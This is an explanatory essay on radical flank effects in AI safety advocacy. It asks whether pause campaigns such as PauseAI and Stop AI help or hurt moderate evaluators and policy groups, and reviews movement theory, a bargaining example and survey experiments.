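# Do Campaigns to Pause AI Help or Harm Moderate AI Safety Work?

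## What a radical flank is, and who counts as radical in AI

The radical flank effect is the influence of a social movement's more radical members on the fortunes of its more moderate ones. The effect is positive when the moderates gain support, money or influence because of the radicals, and negative when they lose them. Scholars first described it in the American women's and civil rights movements. Others have since looked for it in labour, environmental and anti-abortion campaigns, and in uprisings against governments.

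AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Most people who work on it accept that companies will keep building more capable systems, and try to make those systems safer. They study how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend (alignment research), test what models can do and how they behave (evaluations), and draft rules on transparency and testing. Since 2023, a smaller number of groups have campaigned for companies to stop building more capable systems, either temporarily or permanently. People in the field disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how these pause campaigns affect the rest of AI safety work. Some think the demand for a full halt makes mandatory testing look modest, while others think it makes anyone who worries about AI look like a crank.

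### Where the term comes from

Jo Freeman, a political scientist and early activist in the women's movement, wrote of a "radical flank" in the 1975 book *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. Freeman meant groups, including lesbian and socialist feminists, whose goals went further than most feminist organisations would support, and who made those organisations look respectable by comparison. According to Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Freeman concluded that the radicals strengthened the bargaining position of mainstream bodies such as the National Organization for Women (NOW).

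The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the full phrase in the 1980s, while studying Black Power and the older civil rights organisations. He found that the moderates' income rose as the radicals emerged, although the common belief was that the militants had damaged the moderates by setting off a white backlash. As Mary Nell Morgan (1990) explains in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, he measured "exogenous income", meaning money from foundations, churches, unions, corporations, government and other outsiders.

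In a later encyclopedia entry, *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines described the effect as a process involving radicals, moderates, and people outside the movement. The outsiders make the decisions, such as whom a foundation funds, whom a minister meets, and whom a voter believes. A single campaign can therefore help moderates with some outsiders and hurt them with others, and the average effect may not match the effect on any one of them.

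Moderates can gain or lose public support, money, access (such as a meeting with a minister or permission to test a lab's unreleased model) and changes in the law. Chenoweth and Schock criticize earlier research for treating these as the same thing. They argue that funding and attention are intermediate goals, and that a movement can get plenty of both and still fail to achieve its main aim. This could happen in AI too. A pause campaign might frighten a donor into funding an evaluation group and, in the same year, make a legislature less willing to pass a law requiring evaluations.

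### Three ways of being radical

"Radical" has at least three meanings in this research, which Chenoweth and Schock distinguish. The first concerns methods. Scholars usually count a sit-in as more radical than lobbying, and an armed attack as more radical than a sit-in. The second concerns how much change a group wants, from the status quo through reform to revolution. The third covers rhetoric, ideology and willingness to compromise, so a group that uses violent language or refuses every half-measure counts as more radical than one that bargains.

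A group can score high on one scale and low on the others. A treaty lawyer who wants every large AI training run in the world shut down makes a radical demand through conventional methods. Someone who chains a lab's doors shut until it publishes its safety tests uses radical tactics for a fairly mild demand.

The distinction between radical methods and radical goals matters for reading the evidence, because much of the research on flanks concerns tactics, often violent ones. Chenoweth and Schock restricted their study to armed flanks, and compared only nonviolent campaigns that sought to remove a government or win independence, to avoid confusing methods with goals. In AI, the usual comparison is between groups that differ in their goals. The best-known pause campaign obeys the law, and it differs from an evaluation group in what it wants. Findings about riots, or even roadblocks, therefore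 apply to it only loosely.

### The groups that want a halt

That campaign is PauseAI, which began in 2023 and has national groups in more than fifteen countries. It wants a worldwide halt to work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, until developers can proceed safely and citizens have democratic control over the technology. PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Large training runs and new releases would need the agency's approval. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, without a guarantee of its safety. This restriction covered models with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and models their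 makers expected to outperform GPT-4. Labs passed these limits long ago. PauseAI now asks more simply for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, which would ultimately depend on a binding treaty.

Much of this plan would be familiar to a moderate. It includes model evaluations, red-teaming (attacks on a model by testers who look for its faults) and oversight during training, though PauseAI cautions that evaluations alone will not be enough. Most moderates would let development continue during testing, whereas PauseAI would pause it by default until somebody has shown that the next step is safe, and accepts that nobody may ever show this.

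PauseAI has strict rules on tactics. Its code of conduct commits protesters to nonviolence and to obeying the law, partly for strategic reasons: "Violence is the quickest way to undermine our message." After attacks on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and on his home, PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned the attacks as morally wrong and presented the group as a movement that brings industry into the discussion. Its organisers do not consider themselves a radical flank. They see their protests as a way to show politicians how many voters care. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leadership, shares the demand but speaks more harshly in public about people who work for the labs.

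Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and started Stop AI because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Farahn Morgan (2026), who interviewed Stop AI members for the magazine UnHerd, describes them blocking office entrances and chaining doors shut. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old Stop AI organiser, went to jail for locking OpenAI's doors. Her term was 14 days, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) identifies her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. The same month, police also arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington lobbying office for two hours, according to Wilkins's *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026).

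Stop AI also wants more than PauseAI does. In an undated proposal, it demanded a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as smarter-than-human AI, and the destruction of every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4. It also demanded an eventual cap on training at 10^12 operations, roughly what a modern phone chip can do in a second. It planned to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it took from Chenoweth's research on the overthrow of governments. By January 2026, Stop AI had shortened its demands to a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people.

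Stop AI differs from PauseAI at least as much in wanting a permanent ban as in using blockades. PauseAI needs safety research to succeed, because that is what would end the pause. Stop AI's proposal calls AI safety "an illusion" and would admit only people who believe that controlling an AGI is impossible to a federal AI agency. On that view, most moderate safety work has no point. The group's rhetoric, however, has become less radical. Members once carried a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Farahn Morgan reports that under a leader elected in autumn 2025, the group began to talk less about extinction alone and more about jobs, surveillance and weapons, though members still defended civil disobedience.

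The other advocates of a halt mostly work through conventional channels such as open letters, briefings for legislators and policy papers. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the open letter of March 2023 that asked labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In October 2025 it published a statement whose signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. A lab could accept this and keep training models as long as it did not regard the next one as superintelligent, so the demand restricts labs less today than PauseAI's does. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators one at a time, also seeks a prohibition on superintelligence.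 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, pursues a sweeping demand through policy papers. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, drew on the institute's work to propose a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research.

Two proposals are more moderate because they attach conditions to a pause. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a treaty under which countries would pause only when government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. In July 2026, marchers in San Francisco asked the head of every major lab to promise publicly to pause if every other major lab credibly did the same. The novelist Robin Sloan makes clear in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he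 joined because of that wording and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

### The moderates

Moderates in AI safety evaluate models at government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute or independent groups such as METR, work as analysts at policy institutes, or do safety research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They ask for computing power for alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and rules that require companies to disclose what they find. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a report in the AI policy publication Transformer, calls this the "inside game" and credits it with the transparency provisions of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the British institute's recruitment of technical staff from the labs to evaluate models, and the testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump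 later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act.

Moderates who work from the inside depend on access, and the companies that pause campaigners want to stop control much of it. An evaluator, for example, usually needs a lab's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Moderates in AI therefore risk losing a kind of access that the civil rights organisations in Haines's study did not need, since the NAACP could do its work without a position inside segregated businesses.

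### Radical to whom?

Haines defines actors as radical or moderate by how legitimate the relevant outsiders consider their aims, language and tactics, so the same demand can be radical to one audience and moderate to another. In AI, these audiences differ greatly. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports an American poll, released with the institute's statement, in which 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's position is common sense to those respondents, but it may look reckless to a ministry courting investment in data centres, and a general pause would suspend a lab's main line of business.

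Even the statement's supporters describe it differently. The institute's headline presents it as a call for prohibition, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who supports it, says it does not ask for a ban in the usual sense, according to The Decoder.

Audiences also differ in how well they can tell the groups apart. Late in 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that the authorities attributed to a Stop AI activist, whom the group had expelled after an assault on its leader. Stop AI reaffirmed its commitment to nonviolence, and PauseAI said it had no affiliation with the activist or Stop AI. Someone who works on AI policy would already know the difference, but a legislator's aide who reads one headline about "AI safety activists" may not. The aide might group an evaluator with the activists and judge moderates by what radicals say or do, which is guilt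 by association.

The line between radical and moderate also shifts with time. In an article on the women's movement, Freeman (1975) warned that the labels "reformist" and "radical" conveyed "nothing of relevance" about its branches. Some groups labelled reformist had platforms that would have remade society. In 1969 and 1970, NOW's co-founder Betty Friedan tried to drive lesbians out of the organisation, but by 1973 NOW had resolved to support civil rights laws against discrimination based on sexual orientation. The idea had spread from small radical groups to the mainstream organisation through the feminist press.

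This makes wins and losses hard to tally. If moderates adopt a radical demand and win it, one observer will count this as a success for moderates, while another will say they had become radicals.

The line between moderate and radical has moved quickly in AI. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development, becoming the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That autumn, leaders of the AI labs endorsed pacing, which means deliberately slowing progress in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In 2023, a call to slow down might have marked someone as a radical. It no longer reliably does, though a call for a full and permanent stop still does in most AI policy circles.

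The question is whether moderate AI safety groups do better or worse, and with which audiences, than they would have done without pause campaigns. That alternative can't be observed. Moderate groups have gained some money, laws and access since 2023, and lost some, but over the same years AI improved very quickly and the industry began to spend heavily on politics. Either change could have shifted opinion and policy even if no one had protested.

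## Theory: how a call for a halt could help or hurt moderates

Pause campaigns could affect moderates through five mechanisms. A campaign might make moderates look reasonable by comparison (contrast), put AI risk in the news (attention), or make labs and governments willing to concede something milder than a halt (bargaining pressure). It might also lead people to judge moderates by what the radicals say (guilt by association), or provoke opponents into organising against everyone who wants AI regulated (counter-mobilisation). Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and each produces different evidence.

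### Contrast and guilt by association

Hearing a demand to stop frontier AI development widens the range of what people expect AI critics to ask for, so an unchanged proposal to test models before release seems more moderate in comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, add that people like to think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify with a group that seems reasonable and then support it.

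If contrast is at work, people who have just heard the pause demand should rate the same testing group as less extreme than others do. Rating it as equally or more extreme would count against contrast. So would an equal rise in support for testing among people who had never heard of the campaign, because something else must have raised their support.

A protest for a pause can also hurt moderates through guilt by association, if dislike of the protesters spreads to a moderate group that wants AI systems tested. The moderates should then lose support without having done anything, and lose the most among people who cannot tell the groups apart. If they lost just as much among people who know the groups well, association would be a poor explanation, and those people may simply dislike testing.

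### When people compare two groups and when they lump them together

Psychologists have studied for decades how an extreme example can shift people's judgements in either direction. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, argue that to judge anything, people form one mental picture of the thing itself and another of a standard to compare it with. An extreme example that comes to mind pulls the judgement towards itself if people include it in their picture of the thing, and pushes the judgement away if they include it in the standard.

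The two psychologists tested this by asking some students to name politicians who had been involved in a scandal. Those students then trusted politicians in general less than other students did, but they trusted three particular politicians more. Disgraced politicians lower trust in the group because they belong to it, while the three others look better by comparison. The experiment, reported in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, had only 32 participants, but Bless, Igou and colleagues later found the same pattern in *Reducing context effects by adding context information*.

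A protest outside OpenAI could therefore lower someone's opinion of "AI safety" and raise their opinion of a particular evaluation group. A pollster would then correctly find harm or benefit depending on whether they asked about the movement or the group.

Whether people count an example as part of a group or judge the group against it depends on how distinct the example seems, and small cues can decide that. In a study that Schwarz and Bless review, first-year university students recalled a good or bad event from the past two years and then rated their current lives. Good memories raised the ratings and bad ones lowered them. Other students got the same instructions, plus a few words describing the two years as the time "before you came to the university". Those words made the memory part of an earlier life, so the effect reversed and a bad memory made the present look better.

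News stories about AI contain the same kind of cues. The phrase "safety groups, including pause campaigners and model evaluators" encourages readers to group the two together, while "model evaluators, who do not support a pause" encourages them to compare the two.

Shared features also encourage people to lump groups together. Schwarz and Bless describe experiments from the 1980s in which moderate examples pulled people's judgements of an object towards them, while extreme examples pushed those judgements away. If this carries over to movements, a polite six-month pause proposal might pull people's view of evaluators towards it more than a demand to destroy every advanced model would. The polite campaigners use the moderates' vocabulary, cite the same risks and want many of the same tests. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that AI moderates have not distinguished themselves enough from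 these campaigners.

Timing may also matter. In another study in the same review, people rated a face as less attractive when they saw it beside an unattractive one, and as more attractive when they saw the unattractive one first. Simpson and colleagues suspect that a long gap can also produce lumping, with people applying what they learned about the first group to the second. If so, contrast would be most likely when an audience hears from radicals and moderates in quick succession, as might happen at a committee hearing where both testify. It would be less likely among most people, who pick up bits of news over months.

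Social judgement theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961, holds that people judge other positions against their own. They see a nearby position as closer to theirs than it is, and a distant one as further away. Ganzach's *In political judgment contrast is stronger than assimilation* applies the theory to how people place political candidates. It finds that people exaggerate their distance from candidates they disagree with more than their closeness to those they agree with, especially in polarised times.

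On this theory, a legislator who already leans towards some testing of AI models will see the evaluators as nearly agreeing with her and the pause campaigners as remote, so the two groups will seem further apart to her. An investor who wants no AI regulation will see both groups as remote and may hardly notice the difference between them. A radical flank can therefore make moderates look moderate only to people who were already open to the moderates' views.

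Moderates can try to increase the distance by publicly disowning the campaigners, but this can also hurt their own reputation. Schwarz and Bless report an experiment in which Germans thought less of a political party after a reminder that one of its most respected members held an office above party politics. The reminder had led them to leave that member out when they judged the party. Some supporters of a halt are eminent scientists, so moderates who tell the public that such people are not part of AI safety may avoid some embarrassment but also lose the scientists' prestige.

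### Attention to the issue

A campaign for a pause can help moderates by drawing attention to AI risk, even if nobody compares them with the campaigners. The campaign stages an event that journalists cover, and voters and officials begin to think AI risk matters. Officials then look for a policy response, and moderates can offer one they have already drafted.

*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) describes how Last Generation, a German climate group whose members glued themselves to roads, used the strategy that political scientists call agenda seeding. A small number of activists got enormous coverage, but much of it was about the activists themselves, whom Germans nicknamed the "climate gluers". The paper also points out that when the public loses sympathy with protesters, opponents get a chance to tell the story their way.

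If campaigns help moderates by drawing attention to AI risk, coverage of that risk should rise after a campaign, and interest in moderate proposals such as testing should rise after the coverage. Interest should rise even among people who dislike the campaigners or have forgotten them. Coverage that focused on the protesters and left interest in testing unchanged would be evidence against this theory.

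*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists a sequence of events consistent with a call for a halt helping moderates. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden's executive order followed in October and the British safety institute in November, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of such institutes. A fringe concern had become mainstream in under three years. The order of events is right, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the pause letter and GPT-4 about a week before it, so officials who had just tried GPT-4 might have acted without a letter. A campaign that produced a burst of coverage when few new models were being released would be a much better test.

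### Bargaining pressure

Bargaining pressure does not depend on what anyone thinks of moderates. A lab can consider evaluators a nuisance and still accept mandatory testing because it fears something worse, such as a halt.

Suppose a testing rule would cost a lab 2 units and a forced halt would cost it 50. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. The lab compares the cost of the rule with the cost of a halt multiplied by its probability.

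| Situation | Expected cost of resisting the rule | Expected cost of accepting it | What the lab does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting carries a 1% risk of a halt | 0.5 | 2 | Resists |
| Resisting carries a 5% risk of a halt | 2.5 | 2 | Accepts |
| Resisting carries a 5% risk, but accepting adds a 2% risk of a later halt | 2.5 | 3 | Resists |

In the second row, a stronger pause campaign wins the moderates a rule they could not have won alone. In the third, the campaign is just as strong, but the moderates get nothing because the lab now sees the rule as a step towards a halt. The lab compares the risk of a halt if it resists the rule with the risk if it accepts. It accepts when resisting is riskier by more than the cost of the rule divided by the cost of a halt, which here is 2/50, or 4 percentage points. A campaign that raises both risks equally therefore does not help the moderates.

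A lab could have good reasons for the fear in the third row. A testing law creates an agency, requires companies to report their training runs, and may give officials the power to hold back a model. A government that wanted a halt would need all of that. A failed test would also give campaigners their best evidence.

The example assumes that the lab can estimate the risks and cares only about average costs. A lab that feared a halt more than its average cost would justify would accept the rule more readily. The example also assumes that the lab's own choice determines whether the rule passes, that the lab gains nothing from the rule, and that accepting it removes the original 5% risk of a halt. The last assumption is the weakest. A halt would affect every lab, so one lab's cooperation may do little to prevent it, and each lab may prefer to let the others make the concessions.

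*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) sets out a fuller model, in which two firms compete to work with a cooperative activist group. The group can take only one partner, and a confrontational group attacks the other firm. In the simplest version, each firm offers concessions worth the benefit of the partnership plus the harm it avoids, so raising the threatened harm by $1 raises the offer to the moderates by $1. People then played the roles in an online experiment about a dispute over internet privacy. In games simulated from their choices, a threatened loss of about $41 and a partnership worth $20 produced average offers of about $49 and $51. Offers rose with the threat, but were lower than the $61 the simplest version predicts. The players' attitudes to the groups had little effect.

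In this model, firms partner with moderates because the confrontational group leaves the moderates' partners alone. AI moderates can't offer labs that protection. PauseAI would keep asking for a pause after a lab accepted testing, and according to the paper, more radical activists may not back off after a deal. To offer protection, moderates would need enough influence over the pause campaigners to call them off, but to benefit from contrast, they also need the public to see them as separate from those campaigners.

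If the threat of a halt puts bargaining pressure on labs, we would expect them to concede more as a halt becomes more plausible. We would also expect them to prefer concessions that make a halt less likely, such as voluntary evaluations, and to fight rules that would make a halt easier to enforce. If labs conceded at the same pace however plausible a halt seemed, that would be evidence against bargaining pressure.

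### Counter-mobilisation

A lab can also spend money on making a halt less likely. If, in the second row of the table, 1 unit of lobbying would defeat the testing rule and cut the risk of a halt from 5% to 1%, lobbying would bring the lab's total expected cost to 1.5, which is less than the cost of either accepting the rule or passively resisting it. When the risk is only 1% to begin with, lobbying can save at most 0.5, which is less than it costs. A threat large enough to persuade a lab to make a concession may therefore also be large enough to persuade it to fund an opposition. Once that opposition has staff, donors and friendly legislators, it can fight the next testing bill at little extra cost.

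Opponents also have a reason to blur the distinctions that contrast depends on. Simpson and colleagues note that leaders of a counter-movement may deliberately tie moderates to radicals, which could cancel a positive flank effect or turn it negative. In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Grandy and Hiatt (2023) give an example from the American anti-abortion movement. After extremists burned down clinics, politicians used the violence to discredit the whole movement, including moderate groups. Moderates can correct listeners who confuse the two groups out of ignorance, but explaining the difference won't stop a paid opponent from lumping them together.

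If pause campaigns cause counter-mobilisation, opponents should spend more after the campaigns gain support, and they should quote demands for a halt in their advertisements against testing bills. But testing rules cost companies money, so companies have a reason to fight them even if nobody demands a halt. If companies spent just as heavily against testing bills in places without pause campaigns, the campaigns are unlikely to be the cause of the spending.

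### How the effects differ by audience

Most voters could not name an AI safety organisation, so they have little basis for comparing moderate groups with radical ones. A campaign should affect these voters mainly by drawing their attention to AI risk, and to a lesser extent by leading them to see all the groups as the same. After a visible campaign, voters should worry more about AI and favour testing when a pollster describes it, while their opinion of "AI activists" stays flat or falls. The campaign may also move mostly people who were already worried. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, reason that opponents of a cause won't join or fund any of its groups, whatever methods those groups use, so flank effects on active support should appear mainly among sympathisers.

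Labs already know what each group wants, so contrast should barely affect them, and they should respond mainly to the probability of a halt. Guilt by association could still affect how they treat moderates. A lab that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model may turn away an evaluator whose staff publicly support a pause, because it expects them to use the results against it.

Funders also tend to know the groups, and a nervous foundation may see a moderate organisation as a respectable way to act on a concern that radicals have made urgent. That would match what Haines found in the civil rights movement. But the model by Baron, Neale and Rao suggests that if the cooperative group's bargaining power comes from the confrontational group's threat, donors who notice this should move money from the cooperative group to the confrontational one. In the model, a cooperative group that cares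 about the total achieved by both should pay half the cost of the other's campaign. Moderates might then gain influence while losing income. A funder worried about its own reputation might instead drop both groups.

The mechanisms affect legislators in opposite ways. Attention brings them worried constituents, and a bill to ban superintelligence can make a testing bill look like the sensible compromise. But counter-mobilisation affects them more directly than anyone else, since they need campaign money and opponents can run advertisements against them. Legislators in close races may therefore avoid the whole subject, even if those in safe seats may benefit from the contrast.

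Officials who apply the law face different pressures from those who write it, and Grandy and Hiatt have evidence that this can reverse the effect. They studied 778 applications to license American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. Some opponents protested and demanded that regulators refuse a licence, while others filed formal objections asking for milder changes. When a plant faced both, approval took 90% longer in states that left regulators a lot of discretion and 33% less time in states that left them little. In the full sample, the combination had no clear effect.

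Grandy and Hiatt explain this by who takes the blame. Regulators with wide discretion are held responsible for their decisions, so when protesters attack them, they settle with the moderates to end the trouble. Regulators with little discretion can point to the legislators who wrote the rules, and the legislators can dismiss everyone involved as extremists. The finding of a delay is the stronger of the two. Only 187 applications fell in the low-discretion group, and activists used both methods on about 12% of all applications, so the 33% figure may be based on about two dozen cases. The researchers also inferred discretion from each state's property laws and did not observe anyone's motives, although a different measure of discretion gave the same pattern.

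The same split could appear in AI. After a large pause protest, a government safety institute that chooses its own work might test models more strictly, as moderates want. But the legislature might become less willing to give the institute legal powers, and moderates would then lose the law that would have made the tests compulsory.

Machine learning researchers are the hardest audience to predict. They understand the technology, and a halt would stop the work of many of them, but they don't necessarily know how PauseAI differs from an evaluation group. For example, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) discusses the 2023 request for a six-month pause together with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, and reports that both have become known as "the Pause letters", although the sentence about extinction did not ask for a pause. Researchers who objected to that sentence, some because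 they thought both letters ignored the harm AI was already doing, were objecting to a document that had become associated with another group's call for a pause.

An audience's knowledge of the various factions protects moderates, but knowing a lot about the offending faction may not help. Régner and Le Floch (2005), in *When political expertise moderates the impact of scandals on young adults' judgments*, found that people who knew a political scandal well tended to trust politicians in general less and particular politicians more, while people who knew little about it showed neither effect. von Sikorski, Heiss and Matthes (2020), in *How Political Scandals Affect the Electorate*, questioned voters before and after a scandal broke late in an election campaign. Among supporters of the candidate involved, those who knew most about the scandal lost trust in other politicians too. Bless and colleagues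 found that both lumping and contrast weakened when people also thought of other politicians.

An AI policy specialist who can name twenty safety groups should therefore think no worse of the field after one bad protest, and may think somewhat better of the evaluators. Someone who has heard of neither the protest nor the evaluators won't react. Moderates could lose the most support among people in between, such as a researcher or legislative aide who has followed the protest closely but has never heard of anyone else in AI safety.

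## Controlled experiments on radical flanks and on AI messages

In a typical experiment on radical flanks, everyone reads the same description of a moderate group, and researchers randomly vary what they read about a second group. If people then rate the moderates differently depending on which version they read, the description of the second group must have caused the difference. Almost all of these experiments concern climate or animal activism.

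### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and colleagues varied a group's tactics and its demands separately. Their first experiment used 1,116 Americans from an online panel, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. The group's tactics were either marches and teach-ins or, in the radical version, blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails over meat trucks, and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same text about a second group, which demonstrated peacefully for better treatment of farm animals, and rated their support for that group.

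For the second experiment, with 1,656 people, the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data (preregistration). The experiment concerned two climate groups. The first wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The second lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

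When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people's answers vary), enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 56th percentile. People also saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more, as the contrast mechanism predicts. The effect did not depend on which party participants supported.

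A radical demand neither raised nor lowered support for the moderates significantly in either experiment, though participants noticed the demand and disliked it. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it called for an end to all use of animals, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more about a group from its actions than from its stated aims, which it writes to present itself well.

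PauseAI makes a radical demand but obeys the law, so this result suggests the group does little to help or harm moderates' standing with the public. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics that helped. But participants read about blockades in the same paragraph as entrails and threats of violence, so the experiment can't show whether a blockade alone would have the same effect.

In the experimental comparison closest to PauseAI's situation, both groups protest lawfully and only the demand changes. The table shows average support for the moderate group in each version.

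| The other group | Animal rights (out of 7) | Climate (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate demand, lawful protest | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, lawful protest | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Among groups that protested lawfully, support for the moderates was slightly higher in both experiments when the group made a radical demand. If each version had the same number of readers, the combined gain is about 0.09 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.19. Among groups that used radical tactics, support was slightly lower when the group made a radical demand, so the demand's average effect is near zero. All of these differences could be due to chance, but the data don't rule out that a lawful group with a radical demand helps moderates as much as a violent one does.

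The demands also differed less than the tactics did. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics raised participants' ratings of how radical the group's tactics were by 46 points on a 100-point scale, while the radical demand raised ratings of how radical its agenda was by only 26. A more radical demand might have had a larger effect.

A temporary pause on AI might seem less shocking than either demand in these experiments. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a 2025 poll of 1,509 American adults, 67% favoured pausing work on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. People who agree with a demand are unlikely to think it extreme, so it will do little to make other groups look moderate. Stop AI's original demand to destroy existing models would probably make them look more moderate.

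### Whether other researchers find the same gain

Dasch and colleagues designed their experiments before Simpson and colleagues had published, and varied only tactics. In their British study, 485 people read an invented news article about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to environmentally friendly catering. In the two versions relevant here, the larger group was peaceful, and the smaller group either was peaceful too or harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and injured a security guard. Support for the larger group was 3.36 out of 7 when the smaller one was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. This gain of 0.50 SD is more than three times the gain Simpson and colleagues found.

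It is less clear why the peaceful group gained support. Participants rated it as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent (2.32 out of 7) than when the other group was not (2.08), so the extra support can't have come from the peaceful group looking milder by contrast.

The American study, which described a campaign against fracking in Uintah County to 455 people, had a different result. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.56 to 3.83 when the other group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The other group's behaviour did affect support for a violent group, which was 2.70 when the other group was also violent but only 1.91 when it was peaceful. Among people who sympathised strongly with environmentalism, support for the peaceful group rose by about half a point when the other group was violent, while less sympathetic people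 showed no such increase. The test of whether sympathy changed the effect was inconclusive, so this is weak evidence that only sympathisers respond.

The American article said that the two groups had split from a single group over tactics. The British article gave its groups no shared history. Dasch and colleagues suggest this difference could explain why the results differed. If so, the American study is probably the better guide to AI, because evaluators and pause campaigners have much in common.

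*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found practically no effect (0.03 SD). This result makes a true effect of 0.50 SD unlikely, at least among Americans, but the sample was far too small to test for the 0.14 SD effect that Simpson and colleagues found. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 1,600 people. Most participants also ticked only one answer to a comprehension question with two correct answers, so some may not have been paying attention.

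A much larger experiment in France also found no benefit to moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preregistered study of a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, compared a control group with people who learned about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The more extreme the action, the larger the drop. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise. If the five conditions were equal in size, the study could have detected a gain of about 0.1 SD, so the sample was probably large enough to find the effect Simpson and colleagues reported.

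For AI, the lower support for climate policy matters more than the moderate group's lack of gain. Evaluators don't need the public to join their organisations or march with them, but they may need voters to support a law that makes testing compulsory. Simpson and colleagues also asked about climate policy and found no harm from radical tactics, so the evidence conflicts. The French sample was almost five times as large, and its participants read about actions milder than stone-throwing, including an office occupation like the students' protest at OpenAI.

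None of these experiments found that radicals reduced support for the moderate group itself. But in those by Simpson and Dasch, participants who did not read about a radical group read about a second peaceful group instead, so the results show only what happens when an existing group becomes more radical. They would help PauseAI decide whether to start blocking doors, but would not help a donor judge whether moderates would be better off without PauseAI.

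### What happens when moderates disown the radicals

In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the moderates never mention the other group. *They're going too far* tested what happens when they do, in a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults. Participants read about a climate group that used either peaceful or radical tactics, and about a moderate group that either endorsed the first group's actions or distanced itself from them.

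The radicals helped only the moderates who distanced themselves from them. On a seven-point question about support, those moderates scored 4.60 when the other group was radical and 3.72 when it was peaceful, a difference of about 0.48 SD. Moderates who endorsed the other group scored almost the same whether it was radical (3.96) or peaceful (3.84). Participants saw the moderates who criticised radicals as less radical and identified more with those moderates.

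On this evidence, an evaluation group could benefit from publicly criticising Stop AI's blockades, but criticising PauseAI may not help, because its tactics are peaceful. When the other group was peaceful, moderates who distanced themselves from it got no more support than those who endorsed it (3.72 against 3.84), and people rated them as less warm (4.05 out of 7 against 4.43). An audience that finds the demand for a halt as offensive as vandalism might react differently, but the experiment did not test this because it varied only tactics.

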